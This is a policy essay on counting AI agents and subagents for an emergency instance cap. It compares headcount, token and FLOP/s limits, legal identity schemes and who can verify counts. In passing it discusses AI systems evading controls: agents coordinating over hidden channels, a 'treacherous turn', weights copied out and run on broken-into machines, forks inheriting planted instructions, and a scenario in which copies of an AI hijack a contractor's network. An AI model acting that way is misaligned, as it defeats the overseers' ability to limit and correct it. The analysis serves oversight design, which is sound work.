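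A company could also comply by giving each agent more to do, for example by replacing 1,000 agents that handle one task each with 100 that handle ten tasks in turn. The cap would still have some effect, because an agent with a single context can write only one stream of text at a time. At 50 tokens per second, 100 such agents could produce at most 432 million tokens a day, and the tasks would take longer. The cap limits actions less than text, since one short command can start a program that scans thousands of computers. There would be no limit if each of the 100 agents could start other agents that don't count toward the cap.

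## Subagents and swarms

A cap that counts only root agents leaves this gap because many agents can now start others. By March 2026, subagents were a common feature of coding agents (Willison, 2026). Companies call them "instances", though data-centre planners use the word to mean a loaded copy of a model. Anthropic, for example, calls a subagent "an isolated Claude instance" in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* and describes subagents as "separate agent instances" in *Subagents in the SDK*.

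### How one agent starts another

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a program loses data. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the model can call a tool named Agent and write a message describing a subtask, such as searching the logs for errors. The harness then opens a new context containing standing instructions for that type of subagent, the task message and usually the project's own instruction files, but not the parent agent's conversation. The subagent runs its own loop and sends its own requests to the model. When it finishes, the harness passes its final report to the parent.

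The main purpose of a subagent is to save room in the parent's context. A subagent might read 60,000 tokens of logs and explain the problem in 500, and only those 500 are added to the parent's context. Subagents can also work in parallel, and a user can restrict each one to certain tools.

Some subagents, called forks, start with a copy of the parent's whole conversation rather than only a task message. This helps when the background would take too long to explain. Claude Code can start forks without asking the user.

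A subagent may also run on a different model from its parent. Claude Code has a built-in subagent called Explore that searches files but can't edit them. For many customers, Explore runs on Anthropic's Opus model when the main conversation runs on Fable, another Anthropic model. A cap on copies of Fable wouldn't count those subagents.

Scripts can start agents too. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a short program that launches "dozens to hundreds of agents per run", according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. Users can also save a script and run it again later. It is probably simplest to treat each run of a script as one tree, whoever wrote the script, and to attach that tree to any agent that launched it. Agents that an ordinary program starts are normally root agents, so a literal reading would otherwise make every agent in the run a root, even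 though an agent wrote the program.

### Limits in current products

By default, a Claude Code session can run up to 20 subagents at once, in up to three layers below the main conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, defaulted to six open agent threads and one layer, so the main agent could start subagents but they couldn't start their own (OpenAI, *Subagents*). OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allows five layers and five active children per agent (OpenClaw, *Nested sub-agents and authentication*). *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes an announcement that Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026, could direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents. The only available figures for Claude Code's workflows come from a third-party guide, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*.

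| Product | Running at once | Layers below the root | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, subagents | 20 per session | 3 | No limit |
| Claude Code, workflows | 16 per run | Not given | 1,000 per run |
| Codex | 6 open threads | 1 | None listed |
| OpenClaw | 5 per parent, plus an overall limit | 5 | None listed |
| Kimi K2.5 | Up to 100 (possibly a total) | Not given | Not given |

Users can change most of these numbers. In Claude Code, they can set the limit of 20 to any positive whole number. Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit in sessions with "ultracode", a setting that makes the agent plan a workflow for every substantial task, or when a parent restarts a finished subagent by sending it a new message. Workflows and teams of agents have separate limits. An agent that can run commands could presumably also open a new session from the command line, with its own limit of 20.

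The defaults also change quickly. Claude Code didn't let subagents start their own subagents until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic allowed five levels, according to claudefa.st's *nested subagents*. The limit is now three. An emergency order that relied on the product's own limit would have changed in meaning twice in under six months.

The person who starts a root agent may not know how many subagents it has started. Codex used to start subagents only when the user asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer mode in which Codex may start subagents whenever it judges that they would help, although the limits on threads and layers still apply.

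### The size of a tree

If every agent starts *b* others, and there are *d* layers below the root, the whole tree contains

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

agents, root included. With ten children each and two layers, that is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. A cap of 100 root agents would then allow 11,100 contexts.

Most of a tree is in its bottom layer, so an official who wants a smaller total should look at depth first:

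| Limit | Contexts |
|---|---|
| 100 roots, 10 children each, 2 layers | 11,100 |
| Half as many roots | 5,550 |
| Half as many children per agent | 3,100 |
| One layer fewer | 1,100 |

Limiting the number of children per agent and the number of layers in a tree can still allow a very large number of agents. OpenClaw's default of five children and five layers permits 3,906 agents in one tree. Its highest settings, 20 children and five layers, would permit about 3.4 million if there were no overall limit on how many can run at once. A single limit on live subagents, like the one in Claude Code, is much easier to reason about because the shape of the tree doesn't matter.

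### Four ways to count a tree

The hypothetical deployment has 100 root agents with nine subagents each, for a total of 1,000 agents. An official who wanted to halve that number could write the order in at least four ways.

| What the order limits | Limit | Agents left at first | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root agents | 50 | 500 | Larger trees |
| Live agent contexts | 500 | 500 | Fewer, longer contexts |
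| Contexts in each root's tree, root included | 5 | 500 | Running subagents in turn, or starting more roots |
| Agents in each group that can communicate | 5 | 500 | Hidden channels |

Counting roots is easiest, since an operator can ignore everything below them. But if an order halved the number of roots to 50, each could start 19 subagents instead of nine, which would bring the total back to 1,000 agents. If each root built a full tree of 111 agents, there would be 5,550. Half of them would need the model at any moment, enough to fill every replica's cache memory. By the earlier figures, the agents would produce over 60,000 tokens per second, more than double the 25,000 they produced before the cap.

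Counting every live context closes that loophole. The company could keep all 100 roots with four subagents each, or 50 roots with nine each. Either way, the agents' output would fall to about 14,500 tokens per second, as it did when the company stopped half its agents. The company could also merge contexts, replacing ten subagents that hold 5,000 tokens each with one agent that does all their work in a context of 50,000 tokens. The count would fall from ten to one, but the work would still need about 16 gigabytes of cache. It would also be slower, as with any cap on agents.

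This rule has some awkward effects. A parent usually counts while it waits for its children, so three contexts can be live when only the one at the bottom is working. A subagent can also finish its turn and leave a command running, at which point there may be no live context to count. Perhaps more seriously, the rule discourages the sensible precaution of handing searches to a read-only subagent, because an agent that does so counts as two, while one that reads, edits and runs commands in a single context counts as one. Officials could count read-only subagents at a lower rate, but they would have to check what each subagent's tools can actually do.

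A shared budget gives each root a fixed number of places for its whole tree. With five places, the root takes one and can run four subagents at a time. Nine subtasks of ten minutes each would take ten minutes if all nine subagents ran together, and thirty minutes if only four could run at a time. Claude Code can resume a finished subagent with its full history, so a root could keep nine specialised subagents and run four at a time.

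Each harness can enforce its own budget without tracking the other 99 trees, which is an advantage over one large count. Claude Code's limit of 20 places already works roughly like this. But a limit of 20 would not constrain this deployment, because a hundred roots with 20 subagents each make 2,100 agents, over twice as many as it has. The order also has to limit the number of roots, or the company could start 200 roots with five places each. With both limits, the maximum is the number of roots times the budget. This combination seems the most practical headcount rule, at least where the operator controls the harness. The budget could also be an amount of computing work instead of a number of places.

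The last rule treats all agents that can exchange messages as one group and limits the group's size. Every subagent has to report to its parent, so all the agents in a tree belong to the same group. A limit of five agents per group would therefore shrink each tree just as a budget of five places would.

The rule differs from a budget when trees are connected. If all 1,000 agents can post on a shared message board, they form one group. Under a limit of ten agents per group, the company would have to close the board but could keep every agent running. That would satisfy an official worried about coordination, but not one worried about the volume of harmful work, because the agents would still produce 25,000 tokens per second.

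But groups are hard to measure. Claude Code's subagents can message other named agents in the same session, and if the user enables it, sessions can message one another, even on different machines. Subagents can also keep notes in a project folder shared by the whole team. Everyone's agents on one software project might form a single group on a strict reading, while on a loose reading, even two agents that leave each other notes in a file aren't connected. The Hugging Face agents built their board in a service not meant for messages, so a count based on permitted channels would have treated each agent as a separate group.

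### When two agents are "the same AI"

An official might treat several agents as one because they communicate or because they are linked in some other way. Two agents can be the same AI in one sense but not in another.

| What the agents share | Which agents it links | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every agent on that model | A fault in the weights affects all of them |
| Original training, with different later training | An agent and a monitor that developers made from the same base model | The monitor may have the same faults, or recognise the agent's hints |
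| Context | A fork and its parent, up to the point where they split | Both start with the same plans and the same planted instructions |
| Memory | Agents that read and write the same notes | A plan can pass between agents that never exchange a message |
| Reward in training | Agents that developers trained for a joint result | Training gave them a reason to help one another |

A model's role can also affect its behaviour. If developers use different rewards for writing code and for criticising it, the model may behave quite differently in the two jobs, provided it can tell which one it is doing. A coder and a reviewer with identical weights might then be less alike than two coders.

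A fork in the hypothetical deployment shares the root's weights and context, while a fresh subagent shares only the weights. If the root has read a malicious instruction on a web page, the fork inherits it, but a fresh subagent sees it only if the root passes it on or the subagent reads the same page. A company that wants one agent to check another's work should therefore use a fresh subagent rather than a fork, and one running a different model if possible.

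None of these links gives a natural unit for a cap, because each divides the same 1,000 agents differently. They count as one AI if grouped by weights and about 1,000 if grouped by context. The links can still help an official decide what to cut, since shutting down a message board doesn't separate agents that share notes, and deleting the notes doesn't fix a fault in the weights.

### Thin and thick identity

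Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, ask how to count AIs for a different reason, which is to establish legally which AI caused a harm. In their main example, set in 2030, a home user accepts Claude's offer to speed up the internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service that runs on GPT-7, while cheap Qwen agents examine nearby routers and Alexa coordinates. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and a Claude that nobody recognises seems to have approved the change.

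Arbel and colleagues think the original Claude and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, depending on what the law is meant to do.

Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. It resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers. For this purpose, the number of Claudes hardly matters as long as each action can be traced to the right person.

Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into agents with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, so the law must sometimes give the agents a reason to behave. They use twins, Anna and Betty, to show why it's hard to tell one agent from two. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. But if each is satisfied whenever either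 gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other continues, so the law has to treat them as one.

By that standard, eighteen Claudes with one goal are a single agent, and a GPT model that shares the goal could be part of it too. But nobody can observe goals directly, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list the A-corp's owners and the cryptographic keys that prove an action is the A-corp's own.

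One AI would hold the master key and could issue limited tokens to others. In the household example, Claude might let one copy inspect the network settings without changing them, and let another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the token before doing business. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the token to the master key and from there to the owner, which provides thin identity.

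Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything, and its A-corp holds them. A keyholder that gave broad powers to an AI with different goals would risk losing everything, so it would share those powers only with AIs it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp would act like one agent with one set of goals, and a court could deter it by threatening its assets.

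This is a prediction based on how ordinary companies behave. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to legal incentives, but it falls far short of showing that swarms would sort themselves by goal.

### Could an A-corp serve as the unit for a cap?

An A-corp could contain one agent or ten thousand, and Arbel and colleagues consider it an advantage that outsiders never need to know how many. That works for liability, because the A-corp pays for the damage no matter which of its agents caused it. But the A-corp is a poor unit for a cap, because each one could grow as large as its computing budget allowed. A limit on the number of roots has the same weakness.

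Counting tokens would be of limited help because several subagents might present the same one, and a subagent that only reads and reports to its parent might not need one. A token shows what its holder may do, so revoking it would stop the holder from signing contracts or spending money in the A-corp's name, but the agent could keep running.

Assigning liability is also less urgent than counting instances. A court can still find the owner three months after the event, as in the household example, but an operator under an emergency cap needs a count within minutes.

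Thin identity could nevertheless make a shared budget work better. The operator has to know which root a subagent belongs to, and whether 200 apparently separate roots have the same owner. If every request to the model carried a signed token, the operator could answer both questions without deciding how many AIs there are in any deeper sense. Arbel and colleagues designed tokens for dealings with banks, suppliers and other outsiders, so a cap would also need a rule requiring the model's provider to check them.

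A budget for each A-corp would give owners a reason to register more of them. Arbel and colleagues consider a similar worry, that AIs might set up a new A-corp for every instance. They reply that registration and capital cost money and that splitting up would get in the way of the work, which is why AT&T hasn't formed millions of subsidiaries. But an owner at the limit of a cap would have a reason to split that AT&T lacks, because each new A-corp would allow more agents. The better protection is probably the public record of ownership, which would let officials add up all the A-corps that belong to one person, though this fails if owners use front men.

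Arbel and colleagues also answer three broader objections. One is that A-corps treat software as if it had wishes and fears. They reply that A-corps require only that an AI consistently work towards some goal, whether or not it feels anything. A cap on copies doesn't even require goal-directed behaviour.

Another objection is that an A-corp might help an AI gather resources for a "treacherous turn", in which the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Arbel and colleagues answer that those resources would at least be visible, that courts could seize them, and that an AI with a lawful way to prosper has less to gain from rebellion. They also expect other A-corps to defend a legal order they profit from.

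This is the objection that matters most for an emergency cap, because an official who orders one presumably believes that ordinary incentives have already failed. Visible assets would help investigators find a swarm, but seizing those assets takes time. Arbel and colleagues also argue that an AI that copied its weights outside its A-corp would struggle to buy computing power. That difficulty wouldn't stop an AI that breaks into other people's machines and runs there, as the models did in Air and colleagues' experiments.

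The remaining objection is that successful A-corps would concentrate wealth and gradually push humans out of power. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax and regulate A-corps. Among other measures, they suggest a licence that ties an A-corp's permitted size to its record of good behaviour. That would come close to an instance cap, but they don't define size. If size were measured in money, a poor A-corp could still run a very large swarm of cheap models.

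## Computing work in place of copies

A company can get around almost any limit on the number of agents by giving each agent more to do. An official could instead limit how much work the model does, measured in tokens per second or arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). One agent writing a thousand pages would then count the same as a hundred subagents writing ten pages each.

Tokens are easier to measure, since providers already count them for billing. But a token from a large model can take a hundred times as much arithmetic as one from a small model, so a token limit only makes sense for a particular model. A limit in FLOP/s can cover different models and chips, but operators usually have to calculate the figure rather than read it from a log.

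### A limit for one connected system

Anthony Aguirre warns in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human ones. Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants governments to prevent this by limiting computation. His chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two hard limits: a total of 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output, including training, and a rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s while the model is running.

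The rate limit applies to one AI system, meaning connected neural networks and the software around them. It does not apply to a company, a country or a single loaded copy. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as

computing used to produce the next output / time between outputs.

A computation counts toward a system's limit if changing its result could change the system's output, and doubtful cases are counted. Agents that read one another's messages belong to the same system because each one's work can affect what the others write. Ten million chats that never affect one another are separate systems, each far below the limit, so the rule restricts connected groups but not the number of isolated copies.

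However, the same appendix gives a shortcut that can produce a very different answer. For a model running at a steady rate, the shortcut uses the speed of the whole cluster. A cluster serves many unrelated users at once, and the shortcut counts them all as one system. On a replica with 80 unrelated requests in its batch, the results would differ by a factor of about 80. An order based on this proposal would have to choose between the two methods.

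Aguirre also proposes that a "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, issue licences for a certain amount of time, computing or possibly tokens. Once a user had used up a licence, the chips would need new permission to continue. If the licences were small enough, the governor could stop a model by not renewing them, and could presumably slow it down by issuing smaller ones. A separate speed limit would prevent any model from running faster than a set rate.

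### From operations to contexts

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight to write one token. The active weights, or "active parameters", are those the token passes through. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can be a small share of the total. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, which cuts the arithmetic per token 18-fold.

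A model with 100 billion active weights, writing 50 tokens per second, uses

2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

for each context. At that rate, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would support ten million contexts.

The real number would be much lower because the model also has to process input. A request that matched the medians Zheng and colleagues found would have 70,000 input tokens, 98.1% of them already cached, and 188 output tokens. The model would have to process the remaining 1,330 or so input tokens as well as write the output, which is roughly eight times the work of writing alone.

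Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed when serving models. This gap matters if an order limits the hardware's rated speed, but not if it limits the operations actually performed.

| What the calculation includes | Contexts under 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
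|---|---|
| Writing only, at full rated speed | 10 million |
| Reading new input as well | 1.2 million |
| Reading and writing, at 30% of rated speed | 370,000 |
| Reading and writing, at 5% of rated speed | 62,000 |

Even these figures leave out attention, the comparison with earlier tokens, which takes more computing as the context gets longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest generation of chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, they could produce 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000, they could produce 500 million. Output falls by a factor of 40 when the input is 16 times longer, partly because of attention and partly because there is more input to process.

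A limit in FLOP/s also has to specify a number format, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 50,000 of these chips. Aguirre's own rule of thumb, 1,000 H100s for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, gives 100,000.

The effect of Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s depends heavily on whether it applies to a system or a company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Their combined rated speed is about 34 times the limit. A company-wide limit would make OpenAI shut down most of that computing power, but a limit on each connected system might not make it shut down any.

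The limit would not restrain the hypothetical deployment. The deployment's agents and chats together generate 40,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model. Generating those tokens takes 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1/18,000 of the limit. An official responding to an incident would have to start from what the company was running that day.

### Eighty fast agents or eight hundred slow ones

A limit on total tokens treats 800 contexts running at 50 tokens per second the same as 80 contexts running at 500, because both produce 40,000 tokens per second.

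The 800 slow agents are more dangerous if the harm consists of many separate jobs, or if each agent is another chance for something to go wrong. They can also work together in 319,600 possible pairs, compared with 3,160 for the 80 fast agents. The fast agents are more dangerous if each step depends on the one before, or if people need time to respond. A run of 100,000 tokens takes a slow agent 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second and a fast agent a little over three minutes at 500. Epoch AI estimates that humans think at about 8 tokens per second, so the fast agents think about 60 times faster than the people trying to stop them. They lose some of that advantage when they have to wait for tools, but they are probably the greater worry in the first hours of an incident.

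In practice, running copies faster reduces their total output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, counts copies as loaded instances multiplied by the average batch size, which is roughly the number of requests being processed at once. It calculates that the same hypothetical hardware could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The operator gets the extra speed by shrinking the batches and spreading each loaded instance over more chips. Total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

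A token limit could therefore have the wrong effect. If an official halved this company's allowance to 10 million tokens per second, the company could comply by switching to the thousand fast copies, which would use only about 14% of the new limit. A speed limit on each context, such as 50 tokens per second, would prevent that. An agent could still go faster by dividing its task among subagents, but only if the task can be divided.

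### Halving the output

Suppose an official limits the hypothetical deployment to 20,000 tokens per second. The company can run all 800 requests at once and slow each to 25 tokens per second, or run only 400 at a time and keep each at 50. Both options cut output by exactly half, whereas halving the replicas cuts it by about 30% because the remaining replicas run larger batches. The company can keep all 1,000 agents, but they get less done.

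The company can also divide the allowance unequally. If people's chats keep their current 15,000 tokens per second, agents get the remaining 5,000, an 80% cut. But the gateway would again have to distinguish agents from people.

The order also has to specify which tokens count. If only written tokens count, an agent could still read millions of tokens of stolen documents and write a few lines about them. If read tokens count equally, an agent that resends a long history with every request uses up its allowance on text the replica has already processed. The best rule is probably to count written tokens plus any uncached input.

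### How many AI workers could existing hardware run?

A limit on work requires some estimate of how much work the hardware could do. Several people have tried to express this as a number of AI workers, but the number depends heavily on what they count as one worker.

Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used to serve models in 2025 were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. Allowing for time lost waiting for data, it put their capacity at about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre's limit for one connected system is therefore close to OpenAI's total estimated serving capacity at the time. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active weights, combined this with a separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages, and arrived at 19 trillion tokens a day.

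Epoch then had to decide how many tokens equal a person's working day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covered only tasks the model could do. An older method divides the hardware's speed by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and gives about 100,000.

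| Source | Hardware | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, main method | OpenAI's chips for serving models, 2025 | A person's daily work | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, older method | The same | The computing power of a brain | 100,000 |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing, 2027 | A context in a batch | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Calculated from Epoch AI | Nvidia's newest chips worldwide, end of 2025 | 35 tokens per second | 14 to 570 million |

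The last row divides Epoch's estimates of total output by the slowest speed it thinks users will accept. These figures measure hardware more reliably than those in the other rows, because Epoch checked its formulas against 111 test runs on real chips. But they assume that every chip runs the same model, and most of the range comes from differences in context length. Epoch expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year.

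01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital workers, each writing 100 tokens per second. It is hard to put much weight on this estimate because it ignores the computation needed to read input and assumes a peak of 375 tokens per second per chip, compared with about 5,600 in Epoch AI's calculation for newer chips.

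The 2027 figures are forecasts for AI research inside a single company and are at least ten times Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats a definition from his 2024 essay, in which the hardware used to train a powerful AI could later run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he doesn't define an instance.

None of these numbers would be safe to write into an order. The same company, using the same chips, can be counted as having 100,000 workers or 7 million depending on how its total tokens per second are divided into workers, but that total stays the same.

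### Efficiency gains

A limit in FLOP/s becomes looser as developers learn to get more from each operation. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the computing needed for a given performance fell two- to sixfold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware and found a gain of about threefold a year. It compares this with an energy study that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year if the period was two full years.

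The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which deals with training, contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own finding that the gain at very small scales could be only 20-fold. Those figures work out to 2.7-fold and 1.35-fold a year.

Suppose a fixed limit allows the work of ten million contexts today.

| Yearly gain | Work allowed after one year | After two years | Increase in the first two weeks |
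|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 18 million contexts | 32 million | 2% |
| 3-fold | 30 million | 90 million | 4% |
| 6-fold | 60 million | 360 million | 7% |

This erosion is a serious problem for a permanent limit like Aguirre's, but a minor one for an emergency cap that lasts two weeks. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computing each year, and accepts that a computing limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved as quickly. To address this, he proposes letting an international agency lower the limit.

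Output per chip can also jump all at once. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2 on the same chips. Most big providers probably use it already, but one that didn't could adopt it and almost double its output while staying within a limit on hardware. A limit in tokens per second would prevent that, though a newer model might still do more with each token.

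The copies allowed under the limit might produce the gains themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that do AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing to run training and experiments, which could slow progress. Still, officials can't assume that freezing a laboratory's FLOP/s would stop runaway AI research.

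### Stronger and weaker models

Tokens from a stronger model can be more dangerous than the same number from a weaker one. Tadepalli objects to the usual economic models of research because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. In his alternative, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and AI can do only some of them. However many copies there are, output can't exceed

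*H* × (1 − *a*)^(−2.56),

where *H* is what the human researchers would produce alone and *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do. (The exponent depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.) If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise output at most sixfold. If it can do nine-tenths, the ceiling is about 370 times.

The same model can be used to estimate the effect of a limit on computing work. Suppose the AI supplies ten times as much labour as the human team. Halving its computing then reduces research output by 14% if the AI can do half the tasks, but by 45% if it can do nine-tenths. With the weaker AI, research is limited mostly by how fast people do their share, so losing computing matters less. These figures apply to research that people and AI do together, and may not hold for an attack by agents alone. Tadepalli also assumes, but doesn't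 prove, that weak copies can't replace a strong one.

A limit in FLOP/s adjusts poorly for ability. Larger models use more operations per token, so they get fewer tokens from the same limit, but size is only a partial guide to ability. A well-designed model with 37 billion active weights can be much more capable than an older one with 100 billion, and would get nearly three times as many tokens. It seems better to set a separate token allowance for each model, with the smallest allowance for the most dangerous one.

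### Harm that needs few tokens

Some serious acts need very little text. A command that deletes a company's files might take 20 tokens, and sending a stolen password to a stranger takes about as many. Any limit low enough to prevent either would make the model unusable.

The effect of a cut in computing work is harder to judge for longer attacks. If a harmful task resembles the hour-long software tasks that GPT-5 completed with 100,000 to 1 million tokens, the hypothetical deployment could produce enough tokens for between 144 and 1,440 such tasks an hour. A 99% cut would leave 400 tokens per second, still enough for between 1 and 14 an hour. This would greatly reduce a campaign against thousands of companies, but it might not protect the first company targeted.

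### Company token budgets

Many companies already ration AI work among their own staff, mainly to save money. Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that in October 2026 Apple cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and plans to go as low as $100 for some teams. Tesla allows employees $200 a week. According to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*, Uber introduced a cap of $1,500 a month in June after spending its annual AI budget in four months. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes similar schemes at advertising agencies. PMG sets a limit of $50 a day, Roast gives each employee a token allowance, and Dept sets caps for whole teams.

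These schemes are good evidence that metering works in ordinary conditions. Companies can assign usage to a person or team, add it up and enforce an allowance without deciding how many agents anyone is running. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy times, which is closer to what an emergency cap would require.

But most of the budgets are in dollars, which measure work only loosely. By Epoch AI's estimate, $300 a day buys about 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Apple's new limit of $200 would pay for about three-quarters of one agent writing nonstop on Claude, or nearly four on Kimi.

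A daily budget also doesn't limit spending within any one hour. An engineer could spend the whole $200 in an hour by running 18 Claude agents at once. An emergency cap has to hold from second to second, but a daily budget might not run out until long after an attack was over.

The budgets have also not been tested much. Some Apple employees told Gurman that few people used their full $300, and staff who need more can ask senior managers for an exemption. PMG may give a larger budget to people who reach the limit more than once. People under these limits have no strong reason to cheat, but agents in an attack might use stolen login details to spend somebody else's allowance.

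Finally, a company on a budget can move work elsewhere instead of reducing it. Apple is directing some teams to cheaper models or ones that run on their own devices. TechRadar's *Apple set to slash employee AI token spending* reports that the bank Revolut has moved from Claude to open models on its own infrastructure. Anthropic would count fewer tokens after such a move, even if the bank's agents were doing as much work as before.

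## Checking and enforcing a count

Revolut's agents would drop out of Anthropic's count because their requests would no longer reach Anthropic. Every count has gaps like this because several parties take part in running an AI system, and each can observe some of the possible units, has to estimate others and can't see the rest.

### Who can see what

| Where the count takes place | Measured directly | Inferred | Invisible |
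|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The operator's own runs, subagents and waiting agents | Computing work behind each request | Replicas, batches, other operators' agents |
| Model provider's gateway and servers | Requests in flight, tokens, accounts, replicas | Agents, subagents, sessions | What tools do between requests, and work sent to other providers |
| Cloud company | Rented chips, power use, volume of network traffic | Replicas, and whether chips are serving or training a model | Requests and agents, if the customer encrypts them |
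| Chip | Operations, memory use, connections to other chips | Which model is running | Customers, agents, tasks |
| Outside inspection | Buildings, chips, cables | Nearly everything else, from other parties' records | Sites that nobody has declared |

In the hypothetical deployment, the model's provider could report within seconds that 10 replicas are running and 800 requests are in flight. If customers run the harnesses, the provider would have to get the count of 1,000 agents from them. A cloud company that rents out the 80 accelerators could confirm that number and estimate from their power use how busy they are. An outside inspector could count the accelerators on site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections and continuous monitoring can confirm how many chips a data centre has and of what type.

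One company sometimes fills several of these roles. When Anthropic's staff run agents on Anthropic's own platform, the company can in principle count everything from replicas to subagents. The official then gets the most complete count, but it comes from the company with the most at stake in the result.

The provider's gateway is probably the most useful single place to count, partly because a few providers supply the models behind most prominent agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Three developers could therefore limit most of these products, although some customers reach the same models through a cloud company. The index covers only public, general-purpose products that need little setup, so it leaves out the agents that companies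 build for themselves, which may use open models more often.

### Open weights on private hardware

The hardest case is an openly released model running on somebody's own machines. The owner downloads the weights once and then controls the harness, the serving software and the chips. No provider's gateway handles the requests, and no cloud company is involved. Officials might know how many chips the owner bought, but little else.

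The amount of hardware can also be very small. One 80-gigabyte GPU can hold a 70-billion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight and still have room for about 27 contexts of 5,000 tokens.

Most proposals for outside checks don't cover anything that small. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many small clusters could combine for a large training run. Agents could presumably combine more easily, because they only have to exchange messages, while chips training a model together exchange data constantly.

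Officials could instead limit what uncounted agents can do to others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving agents separate channels for using services such as payment systems. During an incident, a service could close its agent channel and leave the human one open. No one would have to count agents for this, but services would have to recognise them, and the paper says they may be hard to distinguish from ordinary software.

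### Logs and traffic records

A provider that runs its own gateway can keep a signed log. For each request, the gateway records the account, the replica, and the request's start and finish times. It then signs a hash of the record (a short code that would change if anyone altered the record) and sends the signed hash to the inspector. The provider keeps the records, and an inspector who later asks for them can work out how many requests were being processed at any moment.

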